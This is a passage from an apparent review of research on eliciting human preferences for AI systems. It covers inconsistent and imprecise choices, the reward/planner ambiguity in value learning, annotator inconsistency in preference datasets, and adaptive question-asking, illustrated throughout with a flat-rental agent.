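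In each question, the students chose between two lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. Some questions were hard, such as the choice between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and one that paid 32, 45 or 56 tokens, with 45 the most likely. Others had an obvious answer, such as 98 tokens for certain against 103 for certain. In one part of the experiment, the students answered each question several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, they answered each question three times in a row, and they knew this in advance from the instructions. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, which removed the incentive to diversify bets across rounds.

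When the repeats were far apart, 90 per cent of the students gave different answers to at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71 per cent still did, almost always on hard questions. They weren't rethinking the problem at each repeat. On hard questions, the median student took seven seconds over the first answer but only two over each repeat, about the time it takes to move a mouse across the screen and back.

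No student wavered between 98 and 103 tokens, which are only 5 tokens apart. Yet in two of the hard pairs the average payouts differed by more than 7 tokens, and between a third and a half of the students gave inconsistent answers. Closeness in value therefore seems a poor explanation of the inconsistency, even after Agranov and Ortoleva allowed for each student's attitude to risk. Students chose consistently when one option was slightly better and they gave up nothing by taking it, but many were inconsistent about trade-offs even when the average payouts differed by more. The small-improvement test relies on the same contrast.

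The students were asked afterwards why they had changed their answers to questions repeated in a row. Of the 52 whose answers changed and whose explanations could be classified, 41 said they had done it deliberately, usually mentioning hedging or variety. Six said they had changed their minds, and only one claimed to be indifferent. These explanations are not conclusive, because people can make up reasons after the event. But the students could also pay one token to have a computer flip a coin for them, and 29 per cent did so at least once. It is hard to see why someone with a definite preference at that moment would pay for a coin flip.

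The pattern also appears with larger bets and in other kinds of choice. In a follow-up with prizes of up to $45, 13 out of 26 students changed their answers when asked the same question several times in a row. So did 34 per cent of those choosing between two schedules of payments, one paying more now and the other more in total. And 42 per cent of students changed their answers when choosing between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal one with a larger total.

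Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most people who choose inconsistently do so on purpose. In the model they favour, a person has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the least favourable of them, so mixing two lotteries can be better than choosing either one. This fits the 61 per cent of students who were inconsistent both when a question was repeated in a row and when the repeats were far apart. Another 23 per cent were inconsistent only when the repeats were far apart, as we would expect if their utilities changed or they made ordinary mistakes. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a person's utility function stays the same while a question is repeated in a row. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out utilities that change with every answer.

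Later work makes indifference an even less likely explanation. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed, changed the value of the other step by step, and let people randomise between the two at each step. Most people randomised in most of the questions, over ranges of values that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". Someone who was merely indifferent at one value should have randomised only around that value.

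If an agent handles unreliable answers by asking three times and taking the majority, it may record a preference the tenant doesn't have. Suppose the tenant picks the near flat twice and the far flat once. The agent would record a weak preference for the near one, but the tenant may have split the answers because neither flat was clearly better. In that case, the two-to-one result gives the agent very little basis for choosing which flat to reserve.

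### Asking people how unsure they are

A more direct way to find out whether someone is unsure is to ask them. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, had people compare lotteries with fixed sums of money. One lottery offered a 60 per cent chance of £35 and a 40 per cent chance of £17, and people compared it with sums from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. For each sum, they said whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. The sums a person was not sure about form an *imprecision interval*. Someone who was unsure from £23.50 to £26.50 would have an interval £3 wide.

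People also had to mark the point on the list where they would switch from the lottery to the money. The experimenters then picked a list and a row at random and paid people according to their choice in that row. This gave people a financial reason to choose the switch point carefully, but they earned nothing extra for reporting the interval accurately.

Across 33 lotteries, an average of 87 per cent of the 79 people whose answers could be used reported some imprecision. The intervals were wider when the prizes were farther apart. In one series of lotteries with the same average payout, the average interval grew from £1 to £6.55 as the gap between the prizes grew from £4 to £24, staying at about a quarter of the gap. The wider intervals may be partly due to the method, since lotteries with a wider gap came with longer lists. But the list can't be the whole explanation, because among lotteries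 with the same list, the intervals narrowed from about 25 per cent of the gap to about 15 per cent as one outcome became nearly certain.

People repeated 14 of the lotteries later in the session. If they had been unsure only because the task was new, the intervals should have narrowed. Half of the average intervals widened and half narrowed, with an overall change of about 0.5 per cent. This is evidence that a little practice does not remove imprecision, although the sessions lasted only 90 minutes and people received no feedback on their earlier answers before the repeats.

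The width of the intervals also predicted how much people's answers would vary. Lotteries with wider average intervals had switch points that moved more between the two occasions. The same held for individuals after Cubitt and colleagues controlled for each lottery's features, and an extra £1 of interval went with about 11p more movement. A researcher can therefore use the interval to get some idea of how noisy an answer is without asking the question twice.

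Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, proposed that imprecision could also explain preference reversals. They found that people had wider intervals for the $ bet than for the P bet. To see how this could cause a reversal, suppose somebody can only say that the P bet is worth between £3.50 and £4, and the $ bet between £3 and £8. If they name the middle of each range as their price, they will price the $ bet higher, at £5.50 against £3.75. But the ranges overlap, so they may well choose the P bet when offered both. A single imprecise preference could therefore look like a separate utility function for each question. Butler and Loomes's model predicted reversals in both the usual direction and the opposite one, and they found both.

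Cubitt and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation has limits. One of their lotteries offered a 4 per cent chance of £30, which pays £1.20 on average. People's switch points averaged £4.78 but tended to be in the lower half of their intervals. The intervals themselves were already high, so people didn't overvalue the lottery by picking a high figure from a modest interval.

Cubitt and colleagues also looked at a well-known violation of expected utility theory, which holds that reducing the chances of winning two lotteries by the same factor should not change which one a person prefers. When the options were £22.50 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £30, 79 per cent of people valued the certain sum more highly. When the chances fell to 25 and 20 per cent, only 31 per cent valued the £22.50 lottery more highly. Yet people with wider intervals were mostly no more likely to switch.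 Someone can apparently violate the theory while being quite sure of their preferences, so an AI system shouldn't assume that a person is unsure wherever their preferences are inconsistent.

It is less clear what an interval measures. People may say they are unsure because they expect their answers to vary, which would make the interval a measure of noise. Or they may feel they lack good enough reasons to prefer either option, which is closer to incompleteness. Cubitt and colleagues compare this second case to being unsure who is president of France, where a person lacks evidence but needn't expect to give a different answer each time. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities. The width of an interval can also depend on how a researcher measures it, since Butler and Loomes found different patterns when people expressed their uncertainty in money and in probabilities.

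### Letting people say that they cannot compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object to the usual practice of making annotators choose one of two responses. They prove that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the system learning from her, because she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. In the setting they study, an AI system chooses whether to act on its own or let a human decide. A system that is too certain of what the human wants and also takes her to be irrational has less reason to let her decide. Forcing her to choose can therefore make a system underrate her judgement when she merely had no preference to report.

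Letting the tenant answer "cannot compare" gives the system information that it would not get from forced choices. Suppose the agent keeps the near flat at £1,500 and varies the rent of the far one. The tenant is sure they prefer the near flat when it costs up to £150 more, is sure they prefer the far flat when the near one costs at least £450 more, and cannot compare them in between. Dividing these differences by 30 minutes gives a range of £5 to £15 a minute. With forced choices, the agent would see only that the tenant's answers became less consistent somewhere in the middle, and it might treat £10 a minute as the tenant's exact value.

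The system also needs a way to store such answers, which a single utility score can't represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention intervals and vectors as alternatives, but the simplest forms of both have drawbacks. If a minute is worth between £5 and £15, the near flat scores between −1,800 and −1,600 at a rent of £1,500, and between −1,790 and −1,590 at £1,490. A system that ranks two options only when their intervals do not overlap would fail to rank the same flat higher at the lower rent. A vector that lists rent and minutes separately avoids this problem, because the cheaper option is better on rent and equal on minutes. But without weights, the system would have to treat saving 30 minutes for an extra £1 as a hard choice. A set of utility functions handles both cases, although the system then needs a rule for acting when the functions disagree.

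The extra answer also causes problems for the person who collects it. Nobody has found an obvious way to pay people for reporting uncertainty accurately. Someone with an exact preference might say "not sure" because the experimenter seems to expect it, and a tired annotator might say it to avoid thinking. The answer is also ambiguous. A tenant who says "not sure" may find the flats equally good, be unable to weigh rent against time, or just want to know whether the trains are reliable. An agent could resolve the last of these with a timetable. Cohen, Jaffray and Said dealt with part of this problem in 1987 by offering "indifferent" and "uncertain" as separate answers, but people then have to know which of the two applies to them.

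The agent still has to reserve one flat even when the tenant is unsure. Butler and Loomes offered people four answers: definitely A, probably A but not sure, probably B but not sure, and definitely B. These answers record which way people lean, but none of them fits someone who doesn't lean either way. Cubitt and colleagues instead asked people to mark where they were unsure and then to choose a switch point anyway. An agent could similarly let the tenant say that the flats are too hard to compare, and then ask which one to reserve. If it keeps both answers, it can reserve the near flat today without concluding that the tenant would turn down the far one next month.

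## What a reward model learns from constructed answers

Even if an agent records the tenant's answers carefully, it can infer an objective from them only by assuming something about how people get from what they want to what they say. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer cannot derive this assumption from behaviour alone, even if they can already predict everything a person will do.

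### Opposite objectives behind the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, p, turns R into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill and all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it.

Suppose the tenant picks the near flat. If we use the earlier formula with a minute worth £12, two explanations fit:

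- The near flat is worth −1,740 to the tenant and the far one −1,800, and the tenant picks the better flat.
- The near flat is worth 1,740 to the tenant and the far one 1,800, and the tenant picks the worse flat.

In the second explanation, the tenant likes high rents and long journeys but always chooses the flat they like less. This is absurd, but no choice of flat could count against it, because reversing the objective and the planner together leaves the behaviour unchanged. An agent that accepted this explanation would try to help by finding an expensive flat far from the office. The Boltzmann model of noisy choice has the same problem, since (−β) × (−*u*) equals β*u*. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible for people but is not learned from their choices.

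These are only two of many explanations. Any reward function fits the tenant's behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Researchers already knew that choices don't fully determine a reward function. For instance, doubling every reward changes no choices, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Observing the person in enough different settings resolves other ambiguities, but it can't resolve the one between reward function and planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every setting.

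When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. A few extra lines turn such a program into an explanation in which the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or one in which they always want to do exactly what they are doing and so never make a mistake. Both are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that reverses both the planner and the reward function is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

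The proofs assume a programming language in which steps like reversing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the empty ones, and they argue for this by pointing to how much a sensible explanation has to specify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what chocolate is worth to these people, we would need to know how much of each price was due to bias, which a record of the prices doesn't include.

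The agent faces the same problem with the tenant's conflicting answers about the two flats. A minute may be worth £12, with the tenant naming rents that are too low, or it may be worth £8.30, with the tenant giving the journey too much weight when choosing. The agent could learn to predict both kinds of answer perfectly and still not know which flat to reserve.

People can tell each other's goals from their mistakes, and often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a value-learning system needs some too. The agent could try to learn these assumptions by asking the tenant which of the two answers was the mistake, but the reply may be no more stable than the earlier answers. In surveys, people's judgements of their own values have changed with the order of the questions.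 Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that some people changed their minds about which answer to a choice problem was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several ways to supply the missing assumption. A developer can list known biases, such as short-sighted planning, and have the system allow for them when it infers a person's goals, but the list may leave out something important. A system could instead learn the biases along with the goals, but without some limit on what counts as a bias, it cannot rule out a tenant who always picks the worse flat. They suggest *resource rationality*, the assumption that people decide about as well as their limited time and mental capacity allow. This would rule out that tenant, but it seems less useful for choosing between £12 and £8.30, since both answers could come from sensible shortcuts.

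### What people judge when they compare

A system that learns from comparisons also has to assume something about what people are comparing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this for tasks in which a person watches two short clips of, say, a simulated vehicle and picks the better one. At the time, nearly all such work assumed that people favour the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards during the clip:

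P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip are. They measure this by *regret*, which for a task without chance events is

regret = V(start) − (total reward in clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the vehicle could still collect from that point on. A clip in which every decision is the best one has a regret of zero. The chance that a person prefers clip 1 is then the logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's.

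Suppose a van loses a point for every step and is four steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other two steps away. It loses two points in each, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be evenly split. The regret of the first clip is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the regret of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first.

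A system can learn the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong model of human preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second, but the only penalty in either clip is for the scrape. A system that assumes people judge clips by partial return can explain this preference only by concluding that the clip with the scrape contains more reward, so it may learn that scraping a wall is good.

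The partial-return model can also fail to determine the objective, however many answers people give. If we add two points to every step, the van gains a point per step instead of losing one. Two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so the model predicts the same answers as before. But the van now does best by never reaching its destination. Under the regret model, the predicted answers would change, because different decisions would now be best. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best behaviour if people answer according to regret, but may not be enough if they answer according to partial return. The proof assumes that we know how people answer, so it is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

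Knox and colleagues then tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two on most steps. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, the partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. When they used the answers to train the van, both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with fewer. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without that batch, the partial-return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

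This was a favourable case for value learning. The participants had learned the payoffs in dollars and practised driving the van before they compared any clips, so there was a correct reward function and they knew it. Even then, the assumption about how they answered made a difference. When an annotator compares two replies to someone whose marriage is failing, there is no table of payoffs to consult, and the developer has no correct reward function to check the result against. Knox and colleagues also suspect that training or interface design can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes, in which case there may be no single right model of how annotators answer.

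### When annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing datasets for evidence that annotators' ratings do not reflect stable preferences. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. They used an embedding model, which represents sentences as vectors so that their similarity can be measured, to find similar requests that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's ratings.

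By this measure, 136 of the 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. These figures probably overstate the problem. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical requests, but only 65 also involved identical replies, and people can reasonably rate different replies differently. The 673 PluriHarms pairs came from just seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought that the requests in four of the seven differed in how harmful they were. In one of these four, the first request asked how a school records its pupils' grades and the second asked about their personal details more generally. The researchers' later breakdown implies that in 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, an annotator rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a sensible person would. Removing these leaves 134,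 or 20 per cent of all the PluriHarms pairs.

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues used the 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator gave different ratings to the same reply from the same model to the same request. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases into four types and think developers should handle each type differently.

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Recommended handling |
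|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
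| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use it for training |

The table can't show how common each type is among annotators' ratings, because it includes only cases that were already inconsistent. The sorting also depended heavily on the researchers' judgement. They considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Their finding that generic content produces non-attitudes therefore follows partly from how they defined non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same ratings.

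The PluriHarms data provide a better test of whether wording matters. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that, in three of the seven pairs, both versions made the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for these, 70.8 per cent were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7 per cent were more than 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart was 5 per cent for harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22 per cent for questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24 per cent for requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

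A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and others might disagree. One reactor request was about "ignoring alarms" and the other was about maximising power output, which may sound less sinister to someone who knows little about reactors. That would help explain the difference in ratings, but the ratings would still depend on how the request sounded to a layperson rather than on how dangerous an answer would be.

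### What filtering the annotators changes

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score. Language models sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the score compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they would vary if grouped at random. Annotators in the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than those in the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated majority votes among groups of five annotators. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests.

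However, this score measures how much people's ratings vary across different requests on the same theme, not whether people contradict themselves. Someone who thinks some privacy requests are trivial and others serious will get a worse score than someone who rates them all 90. So the filter could be removing people who draw careful distinctions as well as people who answer at random.

It is also hard to say how much of the 18.6 per cent is due to inconsistency. In the detailed results, 17 requests changed label when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the percentage from these counts. They also don't report how many labels would have changed if they had dropped a random half of the annotators. They did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say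 it is an open question whether doing so would improve the model.

Another of their results suggests that developers can't solve the problem by finding better annotators. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Inconsistency scores varied more from theme to theme than from person to person, so an annotator who is consistent on one theme may not be on another.

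Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the annotation task itself. A developer can repeat some items, reword others, or swap the order in which two responses appear, and see whether the answers change. Repeating items is the simplest check, and in a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent of them would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. But such checks can miss annotators who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer intended. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each could still pass every check. To discover the difference, a developer would need to interview them or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

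*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small check of how consistently people judge the same pair of replies. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, so they had good reason to care about the answers. The model wrote one reply with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0 per cent. Agreement was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly better".

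With only ten people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. The 58.6 per cent is also less bad than it looks, because someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as disagreeing. Still, the researchers left out the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model. The model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the remaining preferences, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language model acting as judge. Leaving out the slight preferences probably gave them cleaner data, but it also means we can infer little from the result about how well the model would predict such preferences.

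### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Developers already have statistical tools for unreliable answers, such as estimating a separate reliability for each annotator or allowing some items to be harder to judge than others. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the best defence of current practice. If the tools can represent every pattern of inconsistency, it may not matter whether an unstable answer reflected a noisy preference or no preference at all.

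The retest shows why it can be hard to tell the difference. Ignoring ties, suppose that a participant has a settled preference about every pair of replies and reports it correctly 80 per cent of the time. Two answers will agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. Now suppose that another participant has a settled preference about only 36 per cent of the pairs, always reports it correctly, and picks at random for the rest. Two answers will agree with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 68 per cent. Asking a third time doesn't help, because all three answers will agree 52 per cent of the time in both cases. A fourth answer would start to separate the cases, because the first participant would split two against two on 15 per cent of pairs and the second on 24 per cent, but by then many people would remember their earlier answers.

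This ambiguity may not matter much for a reward model. Random answers favour neither reply, so they tend to cancel out and the model will give the two replies similar scores, which is reasonable if people have no preference between them. The developer has paid for useless answers, but those answers do not bias the objective.

Answers that all shift in the same direction are a bigger problem. In PluriHarms, the two software requests had average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3. Many annotators gave the two requests very different ratings, but they disagreed about which was worse, so the differences mostly cancelled out. The two reactor requests had averages of 79.6 and 64.7, and adding more annotators would not close that gap.

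A richer model could include the effect of the wording:

rating = harmfulness + effect of wording + noise

The true harmfulness could then be about 72, with one wording adding 7.5 points and the other subtracting 7.5. Or it could be about 80, with the first wording having no effect and the second subtracting 15. Both versions fit the ratings equally well. Statisticians often deal with this by requiring the effects to add up to zero, which here assumes that the truth lies halfway between the two averages. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and no number of ratings can test it. It can also change what a system does. If a developer wants a chatbot to refuse requests with a harmfulness above 75, the chatbot will refuse this one under the second version but not under the first.

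A developer could ask a nuclear engineer how dangerous an answer to the reactor request would be, but the agent can ask only the tenant what a minute is worth. A richer noise model would therefore help the agent predict the tenant's next answer but not choose a flat.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to the noise-model defence in two ways. First, they argue that the four types of response need different treatment, which a single noise model would obscure. This seems right where a developer can act on the difference, for instance by dropping ratings of greetings but asking a clearer question about role models. Second, they argue that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out. This reply is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency score, which may partly reflect how finely people distinguish between requests.

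### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences change over time and across contexts, and it is unclear what it would mean for a system with broad responsibilities to match them. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh all their values on a single scale. In other cases, they want AI systems to follow norms that fit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on.

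Much of the field would have to change its approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values and never define values.

There is reason to expect steadier answers to questions about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. An annotator who is asked which of two replies they prefer has to weigh tone, accuracy, length and anything else that comes to mind. If the question is instead whether a letting agent should mention a fee before the client signs, the annotator has less to weigh and can draw on familiar practices and perhaps on the law. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values in conditions like these.

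But the PluriHarms annotators were already making something close to a judgement about norms. They rated how harmful a request was, not whether they liked it, and the wording still affected their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the same problem when developers ask people to choose general principles for an AI system to follow. People may endorse an abstract principle they have never seriously considered, and their support may differ between "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Ghafouri and colleagues offer no data on this but suggest two tests. Developers could check whether people give equivalent principles the same support, and whether the principles people endorse predict their judgements when two principles conflict.

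A defender of norms could accept that norms are constructed too. On this view, a rule that tenants, landlords and developers have agreed on doesn't need to match any preference they held beforehand. It has authority because they agreed to it under fair conditions, and everyone can read it and object to it. This avoids inferring a hidden objective from people's answers. But an agreement can also depend on who takes part and which proposal they discuss first. If two equally fair negotiations would have produced different rules, the participants need a reason to accept the one they got, and that reason can't be that people wanted it all along.

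Norms would also leave part of the tenant's decision open. They might require the agent to stay within the tenant's budget, disclose any fees and get permission before signing a lease, but both the near flat and the far flat could meet these requirements. A good human letting agent would then ask the client which flat they wanted, so an AI system that followed the norms of the role would still have to ask the tenant about rent and travel time.

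## How a system chooses its next question and when it stops

An agent asking the tenant about rent and travel time has to decide what to ask first and how much it needs to know before it reserves a flat. *Adaptive elicitation* means choosing each question based on the answers so far. The agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each utility function the tenant might have. It works out which question would help most, asks it, updates the probabilities, and repeats until another question isn't worth the effort.

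### Asking only what could change the decision

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, developed this loop for women deciding whether to have a prenatal test for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests raised the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depended on how a woman felt about that risk and about having a child with the condition. Clinics often ignored these preferences and recommended testing to every woman over 35. Asking each woman about every outcome was impractical because the decision model had 108 of them.

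Chajewska and colleagues proposed treating a new patient's utility function as a random draw from those of earlier patients. If she gives answer *r* to question *q*, the probability of each utility function *u* changes by Bayes' rule:

P(*u* | *r*) ∝ P(*r* | *q*, *u*) × P(*u*)

A function becomes more probable if it made her answer likely.

There are two common ways to score a question before asking it. *Expected information gain* is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the utility function:

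EIG(*q*) = H[P(*u*)] − average over answers of H[P(*u* | *r*)]

Here H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the probabilities are. *Value of information* is the amount by which the answer should improve the decision:

VOI(*q*) = average over answers of (best expected utility after the answer) − (best expected utility now)

These can favour different questions. Suppose the value of a minute to the tenant could be anything from £0 to £32 a month, with all values equally likely, and the tenant answers without error. Asking whether a minute is worth more than £16 splits the range in half and gains one bit of information, while asking whether it is worth more than £10 gains only 0.90 bits. But the near and far flats are equally good at £10, so the £10 question settles which to choose. It is worth about £47 a month to the tenant on average, compared with £30 for the £16 question, because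 an answer of "less than £16" leaves some doubt about which flat is better.

Chajewska and colleagues, who used value of information, proved a general version of this. When the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best place to split the range is always a point where two courses of action are equally good. This makes the search much easier, since the system only has to consider those points.

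Their system stops asking questions when the expected loss from acting now falls below a chosen threshold. For each utility function the person might have, the loss is how much less utility she would get from the system's pick than from the best option. The expected loss is the average over these functions. For the tenant, it is about £47 a month before any questions and zero after the £10 question.

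They tested the system on utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from 51 pregnant women, using some of the women to form the prior and treating the rest as new patients. With the looser of two thresholds, the system asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's assumed age. Its recommendations fell short of the best ones by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the worst fell short by 0.28. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and its recommendations fell short by at most 0.015 on average. The questions also tended to be easy to answer, because they were usually well away from the point at which the woman would have been undecided.

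However, the test took the stored utility functions as the truth. Chajewska and colleagues mention research showing that the values people end up with in this kind of interview depend on the order of the questions. The system needed very few questions to recover the values that a longer interview had recorded, but an interview that asked its questions in a different order might have recorded different values.

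### Looking more than one question ahead

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) penalizes each question for the time and effort of answering it, and allows for a fixed rate of wrong answers. It also shows that a system can go wrong by judging each question on its own.

In his example, six outcomes form a ring. A person loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and cares little for the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which two she loves. It can pick an even gamble between two neighbours or a safe option worth about 0.75. If it asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it, the other one she loves could be on either side, so the best gamble is worth only 0.725, still less than the safe option. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has zero value, and a system that looks one step ahead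 will take the safe option without asking anything. But after that first answer, a second question would identify the pair and lead to a gamble worth 0.95.

Boutilier's solution was to plan the whole sequence of questions in advance. This takes so much computation that he had to use approximations, which sometimes made the system repeat itself or ask pointless questions.

### Language models as interviewers

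In these early systems, somebody had to list the outcomes and the permitted questions beforehand. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, replaced the list with a language model that could ask about anything. They called the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Its aim is to minimise

α × (cost to the person) + β × (disagreement between the system's choices and the person's)

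where α and β set the relative importance of the two.

GPT-4 interviewed people by either making up examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. The topics were which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. The 388 participants included comparison groups who wrote their own instructions or labelled existing examples. Afterwards, participants judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier responses.

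Li and colleagues found that the interviews were often more informative than the instructions or labels, and that people found them less effortful. But in GATE, GPT-4 kept no explicit probabilities and was only prompted to ask informative questions. The interviews ended after five minutes, regardless of what GPT-4 had learned. People also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is useful to someone writing a specification, but people judged the test cases after the interview, so some of the agreement between their judgements and GPT-4's predictions could be because the questions had influenced those judgements.

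Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, put the probabilities back. Their system has a language model propose hypotheses about the person, along with several candidate questions. It estimates the information gain of each question, asks the best one, and starts again with the new answer. To estimate the gain, they use an equivalent formula that needs only predictions of answers:

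EIG(*q*) = H[answer] − average over hypotheses of H[answer | hypothesis]

In one example, the system plays a game in which it has to guess a famous person. Its uncertainty about the answer to "Is this person European?" is high, at 0.97 bits, but would fall to 0.17 bits if it knew who the person was. Asking the question therefore gains 0.80 bits of information about who the person is. The system is almost as uncertain about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who the person was would only reduce that to 0.88 bits, so asking gains only 0.01 bits.

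The second term is useful for eliciting preferences. If a system predicts that people will answer a question more or less at random whatever their preferences are, it will assign that question little value. The system could avoid many non-attitudes this way, as long as it can tell which questions produce them.

Choudhury and colleagues found that language models are poor at keeping track of what they are told. Even GPT-4o regularly suggested hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and it became too confident too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation went on. Their system therefore checks every hypothesis against all previous answers, discards any under which one of those answers would be too unlikely, and gives the rest equal probability. On average, this and their other changes raised the success rate in guessing games by 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting the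 model to ask questions. They also report better film recommendations.

The filter suits a guessing game, where the famous person doesn't change between questions. It is riskier with people who contradict themselves. If the tenant chooses as though a minute is worth £12 and then names a rent that implies £8.30, a strict filter would discard every hypothesis that gives a minute a single value. A looser filter would keep some of them, but the system would then need an estimate of how much inconsistency to expect.

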